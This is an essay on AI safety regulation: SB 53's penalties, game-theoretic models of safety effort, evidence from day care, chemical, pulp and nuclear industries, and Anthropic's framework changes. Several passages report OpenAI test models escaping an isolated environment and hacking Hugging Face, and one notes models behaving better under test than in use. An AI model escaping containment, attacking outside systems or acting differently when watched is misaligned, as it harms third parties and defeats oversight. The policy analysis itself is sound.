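An example with illustrative numbers shows why two developers might both drop a safeguard that both would prefer to keep. Suppose each runs an expensive test before every release, and each makes a profit of $100 million a year while both do so. A developer that drops the test saves $20 million. If its rival keeps testing, it also releases its models sooner and takes $30 million of profit from the rival. But each developer that drops the test makes a disaster more likely, which costs each company an average of $30 million a year in lost customers and harsher rules.

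A developer that drops the test alone makes 100 + 20 + 30 − 30 = $120 million, and its rival makes 100 − 30 − 30 = $40 million. If both drop it, neither takes customers from the other and each bears the extra risk twice, so each makes 100 + 20 − 60 = $60 million. The table gives the first developer's profit and then the rival's, in millions of dollars.

| | Rival keeps the test | Rival drops the test |
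|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the test | 100 and 100 | 40 and 120 |
| Developer drops the test | 120 and 40 | 60 and 60 |

A developer earns $20 million more by dropping the test, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it, and each earns $60 million instead of the $100 million it would have earned if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies in this position could sincerely ask for a law that binds them both, since either would earn less if it were the only one to keep the test.

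Both developers would keep testing without any law if each dropped test cost each developer $60 million in expected losses instead of $30 million, because dropping a test would then reduce a developer's own profit by $10 million. The argument for a law is therefore weaker if developers expect to pay heavily for their own accidents, or if customers notice and reward careful testing.

The example also assumes that the companies choose only once, but in practice they compete year after year. Suppose each developer keeps the test until it discovers that its rival has stopped, then drops it permanently, and that each values next year's profit at 60% of this year's, which seems plausible in a fast-moving industry. Keeping the test forever is then worth $250 million in today's terms. Secretly dropping it is worth $210 million if the rival finds out after one year, $246 million after two years and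 $268 million after three.

The two developers can therefore both keep running the test without any fine if each would catch the other dropping it within two years, but not if it would take three. This may be the best argument for a disclosure law with small penalties. SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, which could help rivals notice sooner when one of them backs away from a commitment.

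But disclosure has limits, because a company can test less carefully without changing its framework. Cooperation also becomes harder to sustain as more developers compete. It can fail if one developer thinks a one-year lead would decide the race, because that developer would care little about what its rivals do afterwards.

### How large the penalty would have to be

If developers cannot watch each other well enough, the expected penalty has to be at least $20 million, to cancel the gain from a breach. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so if the state catches and proves half of all breaches, the penalty needs to be at least $40 million.

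SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far below the $40 million needed to offset the gain from dropping the test. If the developer has a 50% chance of having to pay, one maximum fine has an expected cost of $500,000, or 2.5% of that gain. The state would need to win the maximum for 40 separate violations. That could happen if a court treated every release, or every day, as a new violation, but relying on that would be risky.

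California legislators considered larger penalties. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the vetoed SB 1047 capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power involved for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The next table compares these maximums with the $40 million in the example.

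| Rule | Maximum penalty | Share of the $40 million needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 2.5% |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 7.5% |
| Earlier version of SB 53 | $10 million | 25% |
| SB 1047, first violation, $1 billion of computing | $100 million | 250% |
| EU AI Act, company with $10 billion in revenue | $300 million | 750% |

The fine is even smaller relative to the finances of the largest companies. The maximum is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, and 0.002%, or about ten minutes of revenue, for one with $50 billion. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That half, about $183 billion, is 183,000 times the maximum fine.

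It is better to compare a fine with what the developer would gain by breaking a promise than with its revenue. Even a very rich company has no reason to risk a $1 million fine to save $100,000. If a developer that breaks a promise has a 50% chance of paying SB 53's $1 million fine, the fine should deter it whenever it would gain less than $500,000. That probably covers promises to publish a document on time or run a cheap test, but not a promise to delay a major release by a month. If fines were all that mattered, developers under SB 53 would keep their cheap promises and break or delete the expensive ones.

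Developers also face lawsuits under other laws. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which models it was testing escaped an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

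Bonta also claims that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those practices. If the court accepts his arguments, developers will have had a legal reason, even without SB 53, to keep their public safety promises or to water them down.

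Unlike a capped fine, the amount taken by an order to surrender profits grows with the gain from the breach. In the two-developer example, it would be the full $20 million. But if the state won only half the time, the expected loss would be $10 million, and breaking the promise would still be profitable. Legal costs, bad publicity and court-ordered changes would have to account for the other $10 million. They might well do so, since an order to suspend testing or releases could cost a developer far more than that.

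### Safety staff inside the company

A small fine might still influence decisions inside a company. Suppose a safety researcher wants to delay a release by a week to finish a test that the company promised in its framework. Without a law, the head of the product team can overrule her at little risk. Under SB 53, she can object that the release would be illegal, and the legal department may take her side. This can work even if the fine is smaller than the profit from an early release, as long as it makes a senior person unwilling to approve a breach in writing.

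The law also protects employees who take such concerns outside the company. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers may not adopt rules that stop covered employees from disclosing information when those employees have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities endanger the public or violate the law. Breaking the company's own framework violates the law, so an employee who reports a breach should be protected even if it has not yet endangered anyone. Developers must also give covered employees a notice of their rights, which the employees acknowledge every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

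An employee who suffers retaliation can sue personally, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so she does not need the Attorney General to take up her case.

These protections have gaps. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower provisions, so people who test models under contract may have to rely on other laws. An employee who wins a retaliation case may also struggle to find another job in an industry with few large employers.

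The same law can weaken safety staff's position when they ask for new commitments, because it gives the company's lawyers a reason to resist further promises. The company can also delete an existing promise, which leaves them with nothing to cite. Safety staff will probably gain influence over commitments already in the framework and lose some influence over the next version. Whether they stay may depend on which kind of influence matters more to them. A researcher who would have resigned over a broken promise may stay if the law helps her enforce it, but she may leave if the company stops making promises worth enforcing.

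### Strictness and reach

Some of the disagreement disappears if a legal duty can either strengthen or weaken safety commitments, depending on how much it demands and whom it covers.

The two-developer example shows why it matters how many developers a law covers. Suppose a law requires only one developer to keep the test. The other drops it and makes $120 million. The regulated company makes $40 million, less than the $60 million it would make if both dropped the test, so it has a strong reason to lobby against the law or move its work elsewhere. Safety still improves in the short run, because one developer is testing instead of none, but the law may not last.

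Companies can also escape a rule by changing what they build. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models or uses. Shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability by spending more time on each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that companies may design their training to stay just below a computing threshold.

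SB 53 has part of this weakness because it combines a test of company size with a computing threshold. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it acknowledged that the threshold might miss some powerful models. A company could then keep every promise in its framework and still release a dangerous model that the framework didn't cover.

### How weak rules can backfire

The model by Laufer and colleagues, with its general-purpose developer and its specialist, shows how strictness and coverage interact. The game has five steps:

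1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how safe to make its model, or walks away.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can make it safer, or walks away. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.
5. The companies sell the product and divide the revenue, which rises with the product's final safety.

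Each company maximises its own profit, which is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own safety work. If the developer brings the model to safety level b₀, the specialist brings the final product to b₁ and the developer receives a share d of the revenue, their profits are:

- Developer: d × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²
- Specialist: (1 − d) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how much safety work costs each company. The squares mean that each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. The calculations below set r, c₀ and c₁ to 1 and divide the revenue equally.

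With no regulation, the developer and the specialist each gain 0.5 from one more unit of safety. The cost of that unit is twice the effort the company has already made, so each stops at an effort of 0.25. The final product has a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875. The developer has a good reason not to reduce its effort. The specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so if the developer did 0.1 less, the product would be 0.1 less safe and the developer would lose revenue.

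Suppose the regulator requires the final product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and makes only the specialist responsible. If the developer does nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.49. The developer then receives 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245 at no cost, which is more than 0.1875. The specialist's profit falls to 0.245 − 0.49² = 0.0049, which is just enough to keep it in business. The final product is slightly less safe than it would be with no law.

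This happens because, under the law, the developer's revenue no longer depends on its effort. When the developer does less, the specialist has to make up the difference, so customers get the same product and the developer still gets paid. Above the 0.375 threshold mentioned earlier, the developer's half of the revenue exceeds 0.1875 even if it does nothing.

A strict minimum cannot backfire in this way, even if it covers only the specialist. If the law requires a level of 1, the specialist would lose money by doing all the work, so the developer has to contribute about 0.29 to keep it from dropping out. The product reaches the required level, but the specialist makes no profit.

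Setting suitable minimums for both companies works better still. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, each contributes 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25, which is more than either makes without regulation.

The companies could not achieve this with an informal promise. Once the developer had built a model with a safety level of 0.5, the specialist would make a profit of 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 by adding the promised 0.5. The developer would be left with 0.125. Knowing this in advance, it would not do the extra work. A law that binds both companies provides a commitment that neither could make alone, so the developer can rely on the specialist.

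| Minimum for developer | Minimum for final product | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show that the companies benefit only up to a limit. Minimums of 0.75 and 1.5 leave both companies no better off than without a law, and minimums stricter than 1 and 2 would make them abandon the product.

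Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum on the specialist alone will reduce safety whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the developer's share is larger. However, the developer does not always stop its safety work completely. In one of their examples, the companies negotiate how to divide the revenue after learning that the minimum is 0.49. The developer takes about 88% of the revenue but still contributes 0.245, almost as much as before.

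The model leaves out much of what matters for frontier developers. Laufer himself points out in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that it doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. It has only one general-purpose developer, so no rival can take its customers, and the race in the two-developer example cannot occur. It has no safety staff who could resign, report a breach or change a manager's mind. It also assumes that companies always comply, although SB 53's $1 million fine may be too small to ensure that they do.

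In the model, safety is a single number that customers can see and will pay for. If they would not pay for it, the companies would do no voluntary safety work for a weak rule to reduce. The model also leaves out disaster victims who are not customers. The results are therefore better evidence about which companies a law should cover than about how safe their products would become.

### When approval before release can work

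The strictest protection is to forbid a release until a regulator approves it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the approach of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit frontier AI. Under what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

Approval regulation can increase safety work in two ways. First, the regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would need to launch the product on its own, so the company tests more. Second, drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company will soon need another approval and has a reason to behave well. Critics expect this same dependence to make companies silent, and it could plausibly make a company both test more carefully and criticise the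 regulator less.

Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that help approval regulation to work for medicines. Frontier AI meets few of them fully.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | Further training or added software can change a model's risks |
| Identifiable companies | Regulators generally know who develops and tests new drugs | The leading developers are known, but cheaper training could add many smaller ones |
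| Tests that measure the risk | Trials can count known harms, such as liver damage | Testers cannot list every possible harm or say how likely each one is |
| Visible testing | The regulator knows about the trials and sees their results | Developers limit what they share and keep inconsistent records |
| Visible development | Insurers and drug enforcement agencies make unapproved products hard to sell widely | Large training runs may be detectable, but smaller or foreign projects could escape notice |
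| Supporting institutions | Doctors, professional standards and a manageable number of companies | Similar institutions are at an early stage |

In their judgement, the two greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and measuring the risks. AI developers often use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or behave dangerously. This can reveal serious problems, but testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Banks ran similar stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not consider a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

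Enforcement is difficult even where regulators have decades of experience. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, far more people than work in New York's small AI office.

Another problem is that an AI model can cause damage before its release, whereas an unapproved drug in a laboratory is unlikely to hurt the public. Two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the company had not released one of them. A licence that applied only to releases would have come too late. To prevent such an incident, the authority would have to supervise training and testing inside the company, which would require much more access and expertise.

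Approval regulation is still possible. In 1906, the US federal government gained the power to remove dangerous medicines from the market. General review before sale began only in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Scientific methods improved over the same period. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules for AI, such as registration and reporting, could teach regulators what they need to know before adopting stricter ones. They also do not think that competition between countries must lower standards. European drug regulation was once less strict than American regulation, but it moved towards the American standard.

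They acknowledge that this gradual approach could fail if a catastrophe happened before regulators had learned enough. Moving faster also has a drawback, because an authority that issued licences before reliable tests existed would have power over developers but no good way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Developers might then put more effort into satisfying officials than into reducing the risks.

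## Whether legal minimums reduced extra safety effort in other industries

A direct test of whether legal minimums reduce extra safety effort would measure how much of that effort companies kept after a new law required less than they already did, and compare them with similar companies the law didn't cover. Researchers have rarely had good enough data for this. The closest evidence comes from fines for parents who picked up their children late, a voluntary code for chemical companies, factories with legal limits on pollution, and nuclear reactors that changed owners but kept the same regulator.

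The results are mixed. Small fines for lateness made parents late more often, while American nuclear plant operators developed a large voluntary safety programme under one of the strictest licensing systems in the country.

### Small fines for late parents

A day-care experiment is the best-known evidence that a penalty can weaken an obligation. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. If a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child, but the contract set no penalty. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of the 17th week. The other four centres changed nothing.

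The table gives the average number of late parents per centre each week, calculated from the published figures for each centre.

| | Before the fine | With the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups roughly doubled at the day-care centres that fined parents for them, and did not fall when the fine ended. Most parents still came on time. With about 34 children per centre and a five-day week, the share of pick-ups that were late rose from roughly 5% to 10%.

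One explanation from Gneezy and Rustichini is that the fine taught parents what the penalty for lateness was. Before, parents might have feared that being late too often would lead to something worse, such as losing their child's place. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they had no reason to forget this after the fine was removed. A more popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher late, and the fine made them see her time as a service they could buy.

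If information matters most, developers could learn from SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million that breaking a promise costs little, but they could learn the opposite from California's lawsuit against OpenAI. If guilt matters most, a lawsuit might not restore it, because managers would already have begun to treat a breach as an ordinary expense.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up experiment, produced the same result. It again used six centres with a 10-shekel fine and four without, but this time recorded each family's lateness separately. Lateness increased most among families that had often been late before the fine. If companies behaved similarly, a small fine would do the most harm at developers that already took their commitments lightly.

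However, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues did not reproduce the effect in a survey experiment, *Is a Fine Still a Price?*. They described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked about lateness. People expected less lateness when there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness did not shift in the way the guilt explanation predicts. People may be bad at predicting their own behaviour, so the survey does not refute two field experiments, but it does make the reason for their results less certain.

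Random assignment makes the first field experiment good evidence about the centres involved, but ten centres in one part of one city is a small sample. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine might well have kept every parent on time. The parents were also already obliged to come by four, so the result is better evidence about whether a developer will keep to its framework than about whether it will do more than the law requires.

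### A voluntary code for chemical companies

The American chemical industry created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, when the public's opinion of the industry was falling. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. Like SB 53, the codes listed the subjects companies had to address but let them choose their own targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but the code set no amount. Members graded their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

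King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner than other companies. They used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, in which plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the normal releases for a plant of a given size and type, and scored each plant by how far above or below that amount it was.

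Members improved no faster than non-members and may have improved more slowly. In the main comparison of companies, members' yearly improvement on this score was 0.045 points lower, a small gap equal to about a ninth of a standard deviation in yearly improvement. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, an approach that relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

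After the programme began, the rate of improvement, measured as the yearly percentage change in total releases, rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. The gap was smaller when individual plants were compared, with increases of about 13 points for non-members and 6 for members.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that members reported their releases more carefully from the start and so looked dirtier than they were. The study measured only toxic releases, although the codes also covered worker safety and emergency planning. Its statistical models explained little of the variation between companies, partly because a plant's releases can stay level for years and then drop when it installs new equipment.

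No law required companies to join Responsible Care, so the study does not show what happens when the state sets a minimum. It is better evidence on the safety frameworks that AI developers published before 2026, which also had no penalties for violations. The study suggests that companies can adopt a detailed code without doing much more than they would have otherwise, which supports the case for legal duties.

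But the study also supports one of the critics' worries. King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can be a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, perhaps because they had the most to gain from looking respectable. An official safety certificate for AI developers could have the same problem if it were easy to get.

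Public disclosure may have reduced releases more than the code did. The inventory set no limit on releases, yet the industry's total releases, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. All the larger plants had to report, so King and Lenox had no comparison group without disclosure. Lenox credited public pressure and more efficient production for the decline, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

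The industry responded to the criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, the Duke Chronicle reported. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later called mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable for a programme that may have begun as a way to avoid regulation. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

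These changes show that companies can come to accept outside checks they once avoided, but not that the checks made plants cleaner. To test that, researchers would need to compare the same plants before and after certification and allow for the improvement already under way across the industry. They will face the same difficulty with Illinois' audits of AI developers from 2028, because developers' safety practices will probably be changing for other reasons too.

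### Factories with legal limits on pollution

No regulator enforced Responsible Care, but many companies promise to police themselves while a regulator also monitors them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when such promises led to better compliance and when they were only symbolic.

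Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep them if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

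The two main findings have opposite implications for a law like SB 53. More surveillance should help developers keep their commitments, but the law also makes the framework compulsory. On this evidence, a framework that a company adopted freely in 2023 might have had more internal support than one it wrote to satisfy the Attorney General. The difference may be modest in practice, since many developers wrote their early frameworks while legislators were already discussing regulation.

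The study was observational. Regulators tend to have good reasons for inspecting some facilities more than others, and facilities that volunteer to police themselves may already be better run. The study also measured compliance with the law, so a facility could do well without doing more than the law required.

*Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2003) provides more direct evidence on extra effort, from 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the US states of Washington and Georgia. Regulation had become much stricter over three decades, and the mills had become cleaner and more alike. Most still went beyond their legal requirements in several ways. Pressure from local communities and activists, along with managers' attitudes, explained the remaining differences between mills better than the rules did.

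The mills' extra effort is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies always treat a legal minimum as their target. However, all 14 mills were regulated, so the study cannot show whether they would have done even more without regulation. Some of the extra effort may also have been a safety margin. Suppose a permit allows 100 units of pollution a day, and a mill's daily discharge varies around its average with a standard deviation of 10. A mill that averaged 100 would break its permit on about half of all days. To break it on only about 2% of days, the mill would have to average 80. Its average discharge would then be 20% below the legal limit, even if its managers cared only about avoiding violations.

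AI developers have less reason to stay well clear of the thresholds in their frameworks if those thresholds are vague, because nobody can tell exactly when one has been crossed. Vague wording could therefore reduce safety effort even if developers never intended to test less.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Nuclear regulation is the closest of these comparisons to AI licensing. An American reactor needs an operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order it to shut down. In March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The industry then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to assess plants and press their owners to improve. Companies would have had little reason to pay for a second inspector if they had thought the NRC's requirements were enough.

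The main study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is *Hostages of Each Other* by Joseph Rees (1994). According to King and Lenox, Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He also stressed that it had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) behind it, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

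In Rees's account, the legal regulator made the voluntary programme work. A plant manager who ignored INPO risked a visit from the NRC, which could close the plant. But Rees studied one industry after one accident, without comparing it to a similar industry that had a regulator but no equivalent of INPO. The NRC was also tightening its own supervision during those years, so it is hard to tell how much each body contributed to the improvement.

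King and Lenox list other differences from the chemical industry that may explain INPO's success. There were fewer nuclear companies, and they had less reason to compete because the government regulated their prices. A company that spent more on safety did not have to fear that a rival would take its customers.

Reactor sales offer a test of how much that protection mattered. When American electricity markets were restructured, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others, and found that safety improved after a sale.

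Her summary, published by LSE (2014), reports fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, lower radiation exposure for workers and fewer "initiating events", meaning unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. She cautions that the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare.

Lei and Tsai's *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) re-examined the result for initiating events. After they corrected several problems with the data and methods, the benefit was much smaller, and it was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. The improvement is therefore uncertain, but neither study suggests that owners under stronger commercial pressure cut their safety effort back to the legal minimum.

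This evidence against displacement is weaker than it may seem, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly has no electricity to sell. An owner who depends on market prices therefore has a strong commercial reason to prevent the events that these studies count. Effort that mainly protects the public could have changed differently.

Some evidence from the nuclear industry suggests that legal minimums reduced extra safety effort. *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, a post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, draws on Kenneth Bergeron's book *Tritium on Ice*. Bergeron described how reactor owners spent heavily on preventing accidents but were reluctant to improve containment, which limits harm to the public after an accident. Owners have less financial reason to improve containment because a melted core ruins their investment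 whether or not the containment holds, and because federal law caps what the industry must pay for radiological damage.

AI developers may divide their effort in a similar way. A developer has commercial reasons to stop thieves from stealing its model weights and to stop its chatbot from embarrassing its customers. It gains much less from studying whether its model could help start an epidemic, because most of the victims would have no connection with the company. If a legal minimum reduces voluntary effort, it will probably reduce work on risks to outsiders first.

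Reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had lower rates of reportable safety events, according to the preprint *Uranium Triangle* (2022). The pattern held with many controls and alternative methods. This fits the view that a demanding approval process improves safety, but the NRC did not assign long reviews at random. For example, reviews took longer where state governments were more involved, and those states may also have watched the finished plants more closely.

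### Who could see the extra effort

The kind of rule explains some of the differences between these cases, but it also matters who could see that a company was doing more than the law required.

| Case | What the rules covered | Who could see extra effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-care centres | A price for each late pick-up | Staff, who recorded every late parent | Lateness doubled |
| Responsible Care | Public disclosure of toxic releases, plus a voluntary code | Anyone could see the releases, but outsiders could not easily check management practices | Members improved no faster than non-members |
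| Facilities under the Clean Air Act | Legal duties on air pollution, plus promises to self-regulate | Regulators, where they watched closely | Closely watched facilities kept more of their promises |
| Pulp mills | Discharge permits | Regulators and, to some extent, local communities | Most mills went beyond the law |
| Nuclear reactors | Operating licences | The NRC and INPO | No clear decline after reactors were sold |

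The day-care fine, which put a price on lateness, had a worse result than the permits and licences. One likely reason is that regulators can tighten a permit or close a plant when a factory or reactor owner breaks the rules, whereas the day-care centres gave parents no sign that they would do anything about lateness beyond charging 10 shekels.

Extra effort depended on reward or pressure as well as visibility. The day-care staff saw every late arrival, but parents got nothing in return for being punctual. Pulp mills faced complaints from neighbours and activists even when their pollution was legal, and nuclear operators faced pressure from INPO. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on their wider governance as well as on whether they meet the regulatory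 minimum. An operator that exceeds the minimum can therefore still get cheaper finance or face less legal risk.

Regulators can also miss serious problems in the industries they inspect. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when companies and officials followed formal procedures but overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" about serious dangers. Japan had licensing and inspections too, so the American record does not show that licensing reliably encourages companies to do more than the law requires.

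Five cases are too few to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of visibility, especially because the cases with permits and licences also had the most active regulators. The five cases are consistent with the simple model of displacement, in which a legal minimum does the most harm when it is low and people outside the company stop rewarding safety effort above it.

### How AI developers differ

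Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few in number, and a disaster at one would probably bring stricter rules for all. Reactor owners had a strong reason to watch each other after Three Mile Island, and AI developers may have a similar reason after the attack on Hugging Face. But an industry body modelled on INPO could not rely on the threat of a shutdown by regulators, because the states that regulate AI developers cannot close them down on safety grounds. Developers also compete much harder than utilities with regulated prices did.

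The independent power producers also faced competition, but they couldn't improve their electricity by skipping safety checks. An AI developer that skips a test can release a better model before its rivals do, so the reassuring results from the reactor sales don't easily apply to AI.

AI risks are also much harder to measure. King and Lenox could compare thousands of plants because each one reported its releases in pounds. The risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon has no equivalent unit, and two developers may test for it in ways that cannot be converted into a common score. Kierans and colleagues argue that many developers also reveal too little about their tests and internal governance for outsiders to verify their safety claims.

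SB 53's published summaries and Illinois' audits will help somewhat. But an Illinois auditor will check whether a company has followed its own framework, so a developer with modest promises could pass easily, while one with ambitious promises might have several deviations to explain. The audits could therefore make the more careful company look worse, whereas a toxic release inventory makes it look better.

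AI also lacks a long, shared record of accidents. *Managing Safety‐Related Disruptions*, a study of American nuclear power, used more than 25,000 monthly event reports from 101 reactors, or about 20 years of reports for each reactor. Ten AI developers each filing one report a month would need more than 200 years to produce as many. Researchers could learn from smaller incidents sooner, but only if companies defined and reported them in the same way.

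The courts may give developers a reason to exceed the legal minimum even without good measurements. Kierans and colleagues point out that American judges in negligence cases ask what precautions were reasonable, which can be more than an industry normally takes. In 1932, a court faulted a tugboat owner for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A developer that met every duty in SB 53 could still lose such a case if it had left out a cheap and useful test. But the plaintiff would have to prove that the test would have prevented the harm, which will be harder for an AI model than for a radio.

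The most awkward difference between AI and other industries may be how quickly the technology changes. A chemical plant that uses the same equipment and releases the same amount for five years poses roughly the same danger throughout, but the danger from an AI developer that keeps running the same tests changes, because each new model can do things the tests were not designed to detect. A developer could therefore keep every promise it had made when a law took effect, spend as much on safety as before, and still fall behind the risks. Researchers who looked only for cuts in testing would miss this. They would also need to ask whether the developer had added tests as its models became more capable, and how many of those tests the law had required.

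## How AI developers' safety frameworks changed as laws took effect

If enforcement makes companies promise less, developers' safety frameworks should have become weaker or vaguer around the time SB 53 made them enforceable. Anthropic's record allows a fairly detailed test, because the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, revised it eight times by July 2026 and logged the changes publicly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, says the policy was the first framework of its kind and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

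SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. On 24 February, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. The timing fits the critics' prediction, but SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework probably never applied to that promise, because Anthropic had already written a separate document to satisfy the law.

### Two documents at Anthropic

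Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states in a footnote that the company handles SB 53's definitions and thresholds in separate compliance documents.

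The table compares the two documents, using Anthropic's own summary of the compliance framework for most of the middle column.

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A breach can bring a fine under SB 53 | Voluntary |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research |
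| Meaning of catastrophic risk | Follows the legal definition | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence |
| Theft of model weights | Describes Anthropic's protections | Maintains current protections and recommends stronger ones to the whole industry |
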